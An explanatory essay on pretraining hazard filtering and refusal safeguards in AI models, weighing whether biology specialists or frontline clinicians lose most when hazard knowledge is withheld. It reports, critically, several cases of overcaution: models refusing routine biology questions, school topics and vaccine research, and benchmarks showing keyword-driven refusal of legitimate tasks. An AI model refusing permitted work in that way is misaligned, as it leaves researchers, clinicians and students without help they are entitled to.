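# Who Loses Most When AI Models Are Trained Without Hazard Knowledge: Specialists or Frontline Defenders

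## What hazard filtering removes and who the defenders are

AI language models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, the first stage of training, from an enormous body of text. Some developers remove documents about biological, chemical and other weapons hazards from that text beforehand so that the model never learns what they contain. This is called hazard filtering, and its main purpose is to stop people with little training from using a model to make a weapon.

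Other people may need the missing text. Suppose an emergency doctor in a small hospital has a patient with a high fever, a bloody cough and a job trapping wild rodents. Plague is possible, and because it is a Category A agent, on the US list of highest-priority biological threats, text about it is an obvious target for a filter. The doctor has never seen a case and asks a general AI model what else it could be, which samples to send, which drug to start and whom to call tonight. A model trained on pages about plague may answer well, but if a filter removed those pages, the answer may be thin or wrong, and the doctor would have trouble noticing. An infectious-disease physician would notice, and would also need the model less.

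### How a filter works

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which reports work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the simplest form of the procedure. A classifier (a model that sorts text) scores every document in the pretraining data for harmfulness. The developers drop each document that scores above a threshold, then train a new model from scratch on the rest. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered data from a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered models were trained on the same number of documents. Filtering therefore need not reduce the amount of training data, because other documents can replace those removed.

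In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) put a step that needs less computation before the classifier, a blocklist of words typical of writing about biological threats. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, says in its summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, that the list has about 6,000 terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, roughly nine in ten, pass without further review. The researchers then built two versions of the filter. The strong one skips the classifier and discards every document the blocklist flags, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weak one makes the same cut in the main stage, but in the final stage the classifier reviews the flagged documents, and only 4.96% were removed. The researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged and the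 classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science in the data roughly constant.

"Pathogen" is one of the blocked terms. A hospital guideline on plague would very probably contain it and at least one other blocked term, so the strong filter would discard the guideline, while a classifier might keep it.

A stricter threshold removes documents with lower scores. In an invented example, a classifier scores a paper on making a virus spread more easily at 0.97, a history of a state weapons programme at 0.80, a clinical guideline on plague at 0.45 and a leaflet on hand-washing at 0.02. A threshold of 0.9 removes only the virus paper, 0.7 also removes the history, and 0.4 also removes the guideline. Lowering the threshold catches more hazardous text but also removes more harmless text. Chen and colleagues chose 0.939 for their own classifier and saw no significant loss at that setting on the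 harmless subjects they tested. When they filtered too aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology, as one would expect, since those subjects share the most vocabulary with the hazards. Clinical writing about dangerous infections presumably overlaps even more.

Even the people who design a hazard filter have trouble predicting what it will remove. Chen and colleagues added a second check by a much larger model, which had done best at telling harmful from harmless text in a trial on artificial documents. On real pretraining data, the combination did not reduce hazard knowledge at all. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

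A filter can also remove part of a document instead of the whole. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the unwanted subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. They varied the threshold so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They found that, for the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering did. By the same logic, a token filter could remove a hazardous passage from a long review of plague and keep the pages on treatment.

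The number of models in daily use that have gone through such a filter is not public. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers apply basic data filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues looked at what developers had published by mid-2025 and found none that gave precise details of what it removed, how, or how much. The word "filtering" in a model's documentation can also refer to removing other kinds of material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Developers of specialised biology models have been more open. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the training data of Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals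 and plants. The emergency doctor, who uses a general model, usually can't find out whether hazard knowledge was filtered from its training data.

### Refusing an answer and not having one

Most safeguards that users encounter work differently from data filtering. A developer can train a model to decline certain requests, or add classifiers that block a question or an answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, classes data filtering as "capability limitation" and refusal training as "behavioral alignment", with monitoring and access control as separate categories. Refusal safeguards leave hazardous knowledge inside the model. This makes them vulnerable, since a cleverly worded prompt or a little retraining can bring the knowledge out, but it also makes them flexible.

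OpenAI demonstrated that flexibility on 30 October 2026, when it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to approved organisations only. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model has the same parameters as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, and no added training data. On a test of biological-risk knowledge, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. The share of correct answers rose from 63.3% to 78.3%. OpenAI had changed only what the model would answer, and for whom. It has also trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

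A filtered model has no such switch, so someone has to supply the missing knowledge, either by training the model further or by putting the text in the prompt. The second method works fairly well. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazard information given in the prompt, and they suggest that a developer could connect the model to a database of dual-use knowledge (knowledge useful for both protection and attack) for trusted users only. But a doctor who has not thought of plague will not paste in a guideline on plague. Web search only partly solves this problem. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker with a search tool could have used it without the model, and the same is true of a defender.

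Retraining a filtered model to restore the missing knowledge is harder, by design. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models' resistance to such retraining with some 300 million tokens of hazard-related text. This resistance is the main attraction of filtering for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their parameters. A hospital network that wanted to put the knowledge back would meet the same resistance.

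Some researchers are looking for ways to withhold hazardous knowledge from the public while keeping it available to trusted users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* discusses, alongside filtering, a technique that confines this knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the knowledge in a single model and training the model to answer hazardous questions only when a special marker is present. The developer's software can insert the marker, but users cannot. Both methods allow access to be restored, but the marker method brings back the risk that someone gets around the restriction.

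The distinction also matters for complaints that safety measures have made AI useless for biology, because most of them concern refusals. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes giving several models a question about a laboratory method for selectively breaking open human cells, which is relevant to clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, gave an answer that the molecular biologist who wrote the question graded at 75%. The refusal was a real loss of help, but nothing in the episode suggests that Opus 5.5 lacked the knowledge.

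Such losses vary widely between models and even between weeks. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of refusals on 52 models, found that most of them answered the large majority of harmless biology questions. When SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeated the test over the autumn, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to about 57% in early November, after its release. Nobody can restore filtered-out knowledge by adjusting a setting like that. A doctor who gets a refusal also knows to look elsewhere, whereas a model with a gap in its knowledge may give a fluent wrong answer. The refusal studies therefore can't be used to estimate the size of the loss from filtering, but they do show which legitimate questions lie close enough to a hazard for an automated system to confuse the two.

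### Uplift, and why developers worry about novices

Developers judge the danger of a model by its uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than with the other resources open to them. In a paper quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang framed the question as whether models let novices perform "better than with internet-only resources". Suppose a novice completes 20% of a task with a search engine and 50% with a model, while a specialist goes from 90% to 92%. The specialist still does far better work, but the uplift is 30 points for the novice and 2 for the specialist. (These figures are invented, and trials with real participants give less tidy results.) The measure applies to harmless tasks too, so a doctor who reaches the right diagnosis sooner with a model's help has also received uplift.

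Safety policies use the measure to describe attackers, and the first attacker they describe is usually not an expert. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to make or obtain, and then deploy, known chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team working on new weapons could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists such work now requires.

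In October 2026, according to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) was treating even its smallest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, as having reached CB-1, but held that its leading model, Opus 5.5, had not reached CB-2. Most current safeguards are therefore aimed at novice attackers.

When an attacker is held back by a lack of expertise, a model that supplies it removes the obstacle, and far more people have science degrees than are leading specialists in weapons-relevant fields. The same reasoning supports removing hazard knowledge from a model, because the removal most affects people who have no other source. The objection about frontline defenders is based on the same effect, which applies to anyone who lacks the knowledge, whatever they want it for.

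The protections Anthropic lists for CB-1 include classifiers, controlled exemptions from them and security against model theft, but not hazard filtering. A threat model focused on novices therefore does not necessarily mean that a developer filters hazard knowledge from training data. The focus on novices has also begun to widen. Anthropic applies broader safeguards to Opus 5.5 that also limit biology research with both harmful and beneficial uses, which is specialists' work.

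### Specialists, frontline defenders and novices

A specialist is someone whose training and daily work concern the hazard, such as a virologist, toxicologist or infectious-disease physician. A frontline defender is a non-specialist who may encounter the hazard first: a general or emergency clinician, a paramedic, a member of a small response team, or a student preparing for such work. A novice is anyone with little or no training in the task, whatever their intentions or other skills.

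Whether someone is an expert depends on the task. A family doctor with thirty years in practice may manage diabetes and heart failure superbly but still be a novice on nerve agents, having never treated a nerve agent poisoning or thought about one since medical school. A virologist who can grow and sequence a dangerous virus may be a novice at keeping an infected patient alive overnight. The emergency doctor in the opening case is an expert in respiratory failure but close to a novice on plague, and the same patient presents both problems.

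This makes "novice" an awkward term, because the safety policies use it too. Anthropic's CB-1 attacker has perhaps an undergraduate science degree, and most frontline clinicians have at least that much education. A model with enough knowledge to help the attacker will often have enough to help the clinician. The two differ in purpose, but a filter cannot take purpose into account because it acts on documents long before anyone asks a question. A refusal safeguard can do so to some extent, if the developer has checked who is asking. Such checks currently favour institutions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) limits access to "qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners", a description that fits the virologist better than night-shift staff at a small hospital.

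### Response knowledge and production knowledge

A filter could in principle leave defenders unaffected if the text they need were separate from the text an attacker needs. Response knowledge is what people need to recognise, treat, contain and report a hazard. For example, it includes knowing that a patient with suspected plague in the lungs should be isolated, and that the hospital should alert the public health authority without waiting for laboratory results. Production knowledge is what people need to obtain, make or spread a hazardous agent. The most basic production knowledge is harmless and appears in school textbooks, such as the fact that bacteria multiply in a warm, nutritious broth.

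Many facts are useful for both causing harm and preventing it. Doctors use knowledge of how a disease spreads between people to decide whom to isolate, and the same knowledge could also interest someone who wanted to spread it. WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test that researchers commonly use as a proxy for hazard knowledge, also covers facts with both uses. One of the sample questions that O'Brien and colleagues reproduce is about which viral carriers deliver genes efficiently to both dividing and non-dividing cells, and a student of gene therapy would expect to see it in an exam. The Frontier Model Forum describes this overlap as a limit of filtering in general, because knowledge about pathogens also supports vaccine development and the understanding of disease.

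The two kinds of knowledge can also appear in the same document. A treatment guideline for plague may be nearly all response knowledge, but a review article on the bacterium that causes it may cover its biology, its history as a weapon and the choice of antibiotic. A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard the entire article.

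## The argument that frontline defenders lose most

When a filter discards a review article on the plague bacterium, a plague researcher loses very little, because she has probably read the article and can find it again in a minute. The emergency doctor has not read it and won't be reading it at two in the morning with a patient struggling to breathe. The argument that frontline defenders lose most generalises from this contrast. It has four premises:

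1. Specialists already hold most of the hazard knowledge that a filter removes.
2. Frontline defenders do not hold it.
3. AI adds most to people's performance where their own knowledge is thinnest.
4. Hazard filtering removes what AI would have added.

If all four are true, non-specialists lose most from filtering. An awkward corollary is that these non-specialists are roughly as skilled as the novices whose uplift the developer wanted to prevent.

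No published work appears to make this whole argument. Various people have made parts of it, mostly when writing about refusals, cybersecurity or attackers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* comes closest. It warns that a model that declines whenever it is in doubt "could impact clinicians, frustrate students and educators", and hinder legitimate research. That warning covers researchers too, and SecureBio does not rank the groups. In *Biological Smoke Detectors*, Bray, once IT chief of a US bioterrorism preparedness programme, complains that restriction withholds benefits from the public while malicious people go elsewhere and build their own models. He objects to restriction in general, whoever it harms.

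Students have the most visible grievance. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reports that in July 2026 users posted screenshots of Anthropic's model blocking questions on topics that schools routinely teach. A notice from the model described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now". These complaints are also about refusals, not the filtering of training data.

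### The case for each premise

The first premise is easier to defend if it allows that specialists still have things to learn. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) points out that virologists spend years on several degrees to reach the front of their field. They also learn where to look things up, whom to ask and how to recognise a bad answer. This kind of knowledge helped when Opus 5.5 refused to answer the bede.im researcher's question about breaking open human cells. He and his colleague put the same question to open-weight models, and the colleague, an expert on the method, gave the answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 85% each at their highest effort settings. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. The refusal did little damage because they had an alternative and could judge its quality.

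The argument's premise is that what specialists and their colleagues know is usually enough. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* is a first-hand account by a researcher studying the Lassa virus strains that circulate in Nigeria. He found that ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help, while DeepSeek went on to assist with the design of a vaccine. The case limits the premise, since an expert evidently wanted a model's help with his own subject. If every developer filtered its data, switching models would no longer work, and specialists would have to rely on their own and their colleagues' knowledge.

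Frontline doctors rarely see these cases, which supports the second premise. No ordinary hospital offers regular practice with plague or nerve agents, and a doctor may have no colleague in the building who knows more. The difficulty of the published literature is weaker support. AI Frontiers calls it "largely indecipherable to most people outside the field", in warning that AI now lowers a barrier that used to keep would-be attackers out. The literature is less of a barrier to a doctor, who reads medical prose every day.

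Small response teams have a close parallel in cybersecurity. In *Project Kaleidoscope*, Cleaveland (2026) writes about dentists' offices, food banks, volunteer fire departments and rural water utilities, which often lack both the budget and the in-house expertise for a proper security programme. She expects powerful AI models to harm the least prepared organisations most. Her subject is hacking, but volunteer fire departments would also be among the first to arrive at a chemical release.

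Simple arithmetic supports the third premise. Someone who already acts rightly in 90% of cases can gain at most 10 percentage points, while someone at 45% can gain up to 55. There is also reason to think that AI in particular would fill the gap. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, sees "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesised answer to a typed question and searching for the pieces oneself, probably without success. He was explaining why AI can be dangerous in the wrong hands even though search engines exist, but the point applies equally to a doctor who has not yet thought of plague and so cannot search for it.

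However, people with more room to improve will not necessarily improve, since someone with little knowledge may ask the wrong question or believe a wrong answer. Cleaveland thinks that free tools alone will not rescue her small organisations. She cites a study by the Cyber Readiness Institute in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a security programme as those working alone. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls it "a huge, open question" how much advanced cyber models will benefit people with fewer resources. Experts can also gain a great deal. O'Brien (2026), lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, reports in a series of posts, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, "tremendous uplift" from models that automate his experiments, although he already knows how to code. The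 ceiling calculation does not capture that kind of gain, because experts use the model to attempt more work as well as to get the same work right more often.

The fourth premise is the only one about filtering itself, and its best support comes from what filters target. Researchers who study filtering openly use prerequisite knowledge as a proxy for weapons recipes, and O'Brien and colleagues describe this knowledge as "not unsafe in itself". They drew on about 20,000 scientific papers that the makers of the WMDP test had labelled as containing it. Knowledge that is harmless in itself is presumably useful to somebody, and a filter that removes it takes it from everyone. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, the removal was thorough enough that the filtered models scored close to chance on tests of biological-risk knowledge.

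Filtering may also have a larger effect as models grow. In experiments with medicine as the unwanted subject, Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with the amount of computation used for pretraining. At their largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the medical ability of a token-filtered one with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Their filter targeted medicine deliberately, and a hazard filter would reduce medical ability much less. But the results do suggest that making a model larger will not by itself restore the knowledge a filter removed.

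Other filters have removed less. In Anthropic's experiment, filtering lowered the model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large commercial model announced in October 2026. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures. Nobody has independently verified those numbers. Moonshot also argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Someone securing an old system has to find the flaw first, just as an attacker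 does, so part of the lost ability was probably useful to defenders.

When attackers and defenders need the same facts, a weak filter leaves those facts available to both. The fourth premise therefore matters most when filters work well.

The corollary about equal skill also depends on those shared facts, because a filter that removed only production knowledge would hinder a novice attacker but not an emergency doctor. Bray would add that an attacker also needs practised skill, equipment and reagents to make a weapon, while a hospital doctor already has an isolation room, antibiotics and a telephone.

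Specialists may also be the first to regain access when developers restore hazard knowledge. SecureBio wrote 149 of its 542 test prompts about dual-use research that it thinks models should explain to verified researchers but refuse to explain to the general public. Under that scheme, an emergency doctor would probably count as a member of the public. Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) raises a similar worry about researchers outside Western institutions. Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast similarly warned in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) that a closed process for granting access "might leave out parties that are critical" to protecting infrastructure.

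### Calculating a group's loss

The premises compare what a typical generalist and a typical specialist lose when each faces a hazard. To find out what a whole group loses, one also has to know how many people it contains, how often they face a hazard and how much depends on what they do. A simple formula puts these together:

group's loss = people × hazard cases per person × drop in the chance of acting rightly × value of acting rightly

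For the emergency doctor, the right action might be to isolate the patient, start a suitable antibiotic and alert the public health authority that night. The drop is her chance of doing this with an unfiltered model minus her chance with a filtered one. If the filtered model's answer merely omits plague, her chance is what it would have been without a model. If the answer is a confident diagnosis of ordinary pneumonia, she may do worse than she would have alone, in which case the drop is larger than the help the unfiltered model would have given her.

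The other side of the debate uses the same multiplication. *No More, No Less* (2026), which proposes limiting how much of a model's ability each user can draw on, observes that the risk in any one conversation may be small but adds up quickly when over a billion people use language models every day. Small benefits add up in the same way, but only people who encounter a hazard count toward the total, and they are a tiny fraction of that billion.

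The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an unfiltered model raises a generalist's chance of acting correctly from 45% to 80% and a specialist's from 90% to 93%, and a filter removes both gains entirely. Each generalist sees one hazard case a year, each specialist sees 20, and there are 100 generalists for every specialist. For now, every case counts equally.

| | Generalists | Specialists |
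|---|---|---|
| Chance of acting rightly, unfiltered model | 80% | 93% |
| Chance of acting rightly, filtered model | 45% | 90% |
| Loss per case | 35 points | 3 points |
| Cases per person per year | 1 | 20 |
| Loss per person per year | 0.35 cases | 0.60 cases |
| People | 100 | 1 |
| Total loss per year | 35 cases | 0.60 cases |

A loss of 0.35 cases means a generalist mishandles, on average, about one more case every three years than she would with the unfiltered model.

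### Three meanings of "falls hardest"

The claim that filtering hurts frontline defenders most holds for two of the three loss rows in the table. Per case, the generalist loses far more than the specialist, 35 points against 3. Per person, the specialist loses more, 0.60 cases a year against 0.35, because she meets the hazard much more often. In total, the generalists lose more, 35 cases against 0.60, because there are so many of them.

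People who disagree about who loses most may mean different things by it, and each meaning suits a different purpose. A patient with plague cares about the loss per case, since that is the change in his own odds, and he will do worst at a small hospital. A specialist who complains that filtering has damaged her work is talking about the loss per person, and she may be right that it has damaged hers more than a family doctor's. A health ministry or a developer choosing a policy for everyone should look at the total loss.

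The four premises support only the claim about loss per case. The claims about loss per person and total loss also depend on caseloads and headcounts, which the premises don't cover. In the example, the specialist loses more than the generalist per person once she sees about 12 times as many cases. To lose more than the generalists in total, she would have to see nearly 1,200 times as many. That second figure is not absurd for a very rare hazard, where most generalists never see a case and a few reference centres see nearly all of them.

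The example also assumes that the filter removes everything the AI added, which favours the argument. Suppose instead that the filter spares clinical guidelines and removes mainly research papers. The generalist now drops only 2 points, from 80% to 78%, and the specialist still drops 3. The specialist loses more per case and far more per person (0.60 cases a year against 0.02), but the 100 generalists together still lose more (2 cases a year against 0.60) because there are so many of them.

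Value per case may matter more than any of the other terms. The first doctor to see a contagious disease decides how soon everyone else learns of it. Bray puts early detection at the centre of biological defence and wants sensors that pick up an outbreak days or weeks before patients reach hospital. Where there are no such sensors, the frontline clinician is the closest substitute, and a correct suspicion on the first night may protect staff, other patients and the sick man's household. A specialist's confirmation three days later is worth less because some of the harm has already been done.

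Specialists also make decisions that affect far more than one patient. A toxicologist may write the protocol that every ambulance service in a region follows, and a virologist may choose the viral sequences for a vaccine. In the example, the specialist's cases would have to be worth about 58 times as much as the generalists' for the totals to be equal, and a protocol used in 60 hospitals would be enough to make up that difference. A model could also raise too many alarms. One that makes 100 doctors suspect plague whenever they see pneumonia would waste isolation rooms and specialists' time, so acting rightly has to include leaving ordinary cases alone.

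The formula treats the two groups as independent, but they are not. A generalist who never suspects plague does not call the specialist, whose skill then goes unused. A generalist who is unsure but phones for advice can make up for much of the information missing from the model's answers. The formula also fits students poorly, because they treat no hazard cases while they are students. Any loss appears years later, in cases they handle worse because they learned less.

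### What evidence the premises need

Testing the first two premises requires giving specialists and frontline defenders the same response tasks without AI. The tasks should include cases in which nobody names the hazard, because recognising it may be the hardest part for a generalist. A quiz on plague biology would be a poor substitute, since a doctor could fail it and still know to isolate a patient with plague. It would also help to measure how quickly specialists can look up what they do not remember.

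To test the third premise, researchers would need to randomly assign specialists and frontline defenders to work with or without an unfiltered model, then compare how much each group gains. The people without the model should keep their usual search engine, guidelines and telephone, or the trial will exaggerate what AI adds. Some tasks would have to be hard enough that specialists often fail, because easy tasks leave specialists no room to improve and would make the premise look true even if it were false.

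Testing the fourth premise requires pairs of models that differ only in their filtering, like those O'Brien and colleagues trained, and tests of response knowledge alongside WMDP-Bio. A better test would have clinicians use both models, since some would notice a thin answer and look elsewhere. To test the claim about equal skill, researchers would need to compare defenders and attackers on the same pieces of knowledge, because two people with the same education may need quite different facts. Estimating the total loss also requires counting how many frontline defenders use a general AI model for such cases, because a doctor who never uses one loses nothing when a developer filters it.

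## The argument that specialists lose most and the public loses little

Hazard filtering removes the same text for every user, but most people would never have asked for it. Someone who uses a model to write letters or learn school biology loses nothing when the developer removes a paper on how a virus binds to lung cells, while a virologist may lose something she would have used in her work. The argument that specialists lose most is based on this difference in use. The argument for frontline defenders is based instead on how much each group knows.

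Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, suggested a version of this view in an online discussion in 2026, speaking only for himself. He wrote that knowledge connected with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons might benefit "a relatively small set of scientists", while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. He offered this as a possible assumption and did not mention clinicians or emergency crews. If it holds, a developer can avoid much of the conflict between scientists and the public by giving them different models.

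### Two models from one pretraining run

O'Brien's proposal works as follows:

1. The developer filters the data and pretrains a single model on what remains, up to the end of midtraining, a shorter late stage that uses selected text.
2. The developer makes two copies of that model.
3. One copy gets the usual post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and decline some requests. This is the general model, for over 99% of users. O'Brien guesses that it might be useful up to about the first year of a PhD, and thinks that would be enough.
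4. The other copy continues pretraining on the removed documents and any other sensitive dual-use material, and then gets its own post-training. Only people who have registered in advance, such as biologists, can use it.

The two models share the most expensive stage of training. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes training two frontier models separately, one with advanced virology knowledge and one without, as prohibitively expensive.

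The finding that filtered models resist retraining does not necessarily rule out the plan, because O'Brien and his co-authors tested that resistance with 300 million tokens, and a developer would have everything the filter took out, which is far more. Rathi and Radford, who propose the same split between a public and a trusted version, also think that putting the knowledge back would be reasonably efficient for a developer and still quite expensive for an attacker. Their evidence is that filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training than when it started at the beginning. This supports their view only loosely, because it shows that early exposure to a subject is hard to undo but doesn't show that late exposure can make up for a lack of early exposure.

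Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four dual-use subjects, one of them virology. In one arm of the experiment, they took a filtered model and trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, on a subject that had been removed from the model's training data. With the adapter, the model predicted text on that subject better, on average, than models that had seen the subject in pretraining. Without it, the model did nearly as badly as one that had never seen the subject. The pattern held in further models of up to 5 billion parameters. However, the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they gave useful answers. The paper's main method is a set of removable modules built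 in during pretraining, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, says it has not applied this method to any production model.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a system that would sort a model's answers into risk categories and release each answer only to users whose verified credentials match its category. This system would not need a second model.

The trusted user in such proposals tends to be a scientist. O'Brien mentions biologists, and both Anthropic and Roland and colleagues mention a vetted biosecurity lab. O'Brien's figure of over 99% would allow for other trusted users too. If a billion people use a model, 1% is ten million, enough to include many clinicians as well as biologists if they registered and the developer accepted them.

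### Why Anthropic did not rely on filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, has explained publicly why the company decided against filtering training data as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledges filtering's main advantage, that a model without the knowledge cannot reveal it to someone who tricks the model or steals its parameters. But when Anthropic removed only text directly related to such weapons, the models' abilities in those areas fell relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thinks more research could have improved them, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became "much less useful for science". Anthropic was not sure the reduction in risk would outweigh the loss to beneficial work in the life sciences. It preferred classifiers that screen questions and answers,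 because it can update them when someone finds a way around them.

Wei describes a loss to research but doesn't mention doctors, paramedics or students, who might also be affected. Filtering out a very broad set of biology and chemistry would probably remove much of the microbiology and toxicology that general clinicians rely on. His account therefore supports the claim that specialists would lose a great deal, but not the claim that the public would lose little. It also raises a problem for O'Brien's plan, because if only broad filtering makes a large model safe, the model that over 99% of people use would be much less useful.

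O'Brien told Wei that he wanted to see the evidence before changing his mind in either direction. He asked how much neighbouring dual-use knowledge the models had lost for a given reduction in dangerous ability. He also asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a multi-stage filter, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects or trained the models on extra safe text afterwards to repair the damage. Finally, he asked whether the tests were textbook-style questions or longer tasks written by experts, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

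For people outside the specialist fields, the most important question may be whether the removed documents were replaced. In O'Brien's project, replacing the flagged documents with general biology text prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge, and the filtered model kept roughly college-level biology. If Anthropic did not do this, its broad filter may have removed more harmless knowledge than it had to. Like Wei, O'Brien expects simple filters to struggle with precision, but he thinks too little is publicly known to say how precise a good filter could be.

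The published work does not settle the matter. Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a modest drop in harmful knowledge with beneficial abilities preserved. They presented this as a success, but it is consistent with Wei's small effects. O'Brien has remarked that such positive results are hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI. There is little other work to compare, since nobody had explored the question in public before *Deep Ignorance*, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

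Wei also doubted filtering because models increasingly use tools to look things up for themselves, so removing a fact from training may not keep it out of an answer. Anthropic tried filtering that kind of data too and did not get enough assurance against misuse. If tools easily defeat a filter, it also hinders defenders less, at least those who already know what to look for. Rathi and Radford still see a use for filtering when models have tools, because a model working through an unfamiliar subject will do much of its reasoning in writing. This gives classifiers more text to check, including in the doctor's conversation.

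None of this helps with open-weight models, because a developer cannot restrict the second copy once anyone can download it. By autumn 2026, O'Brien worried that his paper had made filtering look too good. He now argues that filtering alone is not enough for these models, and that the robust solution is to stop them from learning hazard knowledge or reasoning about it when a user supplies it. If researchers developed such a method, neither a hospital nor a virologist using an open model could still make up for a gap in its knowledge by pasting in a guideline.

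### One specialist's work can protect many people

A specialist may get only a little help from a model, but that help can benefit thousands of people. Anthropic's example of a good use of virology knowledge is a researcher creating a vaccine. A laboratory that develops a faster test for a toxin can supply every hospital in a country. This argument from leverage can hold even if AI improves a specialist's performance far less than a generalist's.

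An example with invented numbers shows the argument's force. Suppose a disease infects 2,000 people a month and a vaccine would prevent 80% of those infections. If filtering delays the vaccine by one month, 1,600 more people are infected. Suppose also that filtering lowers a generalist's chance of handling a case correctly by 35 percentage points, as in the earlier example, and that each mishandled case leads to one further infection. Generalists would then have to see about 4,600 cases before their additional mistakes caused as many infections as the delay. If each mishandled case leads to four further infections, about 1,140 cases would be enough.

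The argument holds only if the delay is real. A vaccine must also go through trials, manufacture and regulatory approval, and a week saved at the design stage may be lost waiting for a trial site. Another laboratory may be working on the same problem, in which case slowing one team does less harm. The specialist must also need something from the model that her colleagues and the literature could not have provided almost as quickly. However, much of this work happens years before an outbreak, so counting current cases would miss its value altogether.

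Leverage is a stronger argument for giving scientists full access than for leaving hazard text in everyone's model. The researchers who develop vaccines and tests are relatively few, and most work for institutions that a developer can check. If the second model works as O'Brien hopes, they would regain most of what they lost through filtering.

### What refusals already cost researchers

The best measurements of specialists' losses concern refusal safeguards. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can read files and run software, on 107 biological tasks written by 14 experts. Sixty-one were routine analyses adapted from published research, including one that asked for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. The other 46, called red-team tasks, were fictional requests that looked like ordinary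 research but concealed a hazard, usually in an attached data file. The researchers ran every task three times on each of 16 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that runs it.

The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine, legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. Nearly all of them refused the routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from filters that the companies apply around the model. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the safeguards were reacting to words such as "pathogen" rather than to the biology.

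This is a daily nuisance for some researchers. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes co-author Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who describes his experience using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". Wintermute and colleagues do not claim that an ideal system would accept every routine task, since many have some potential for misuse. Newer models have also appeared since the test. Still, a researcher has good reason to complain if half her routine requests are refused because of a keyword.

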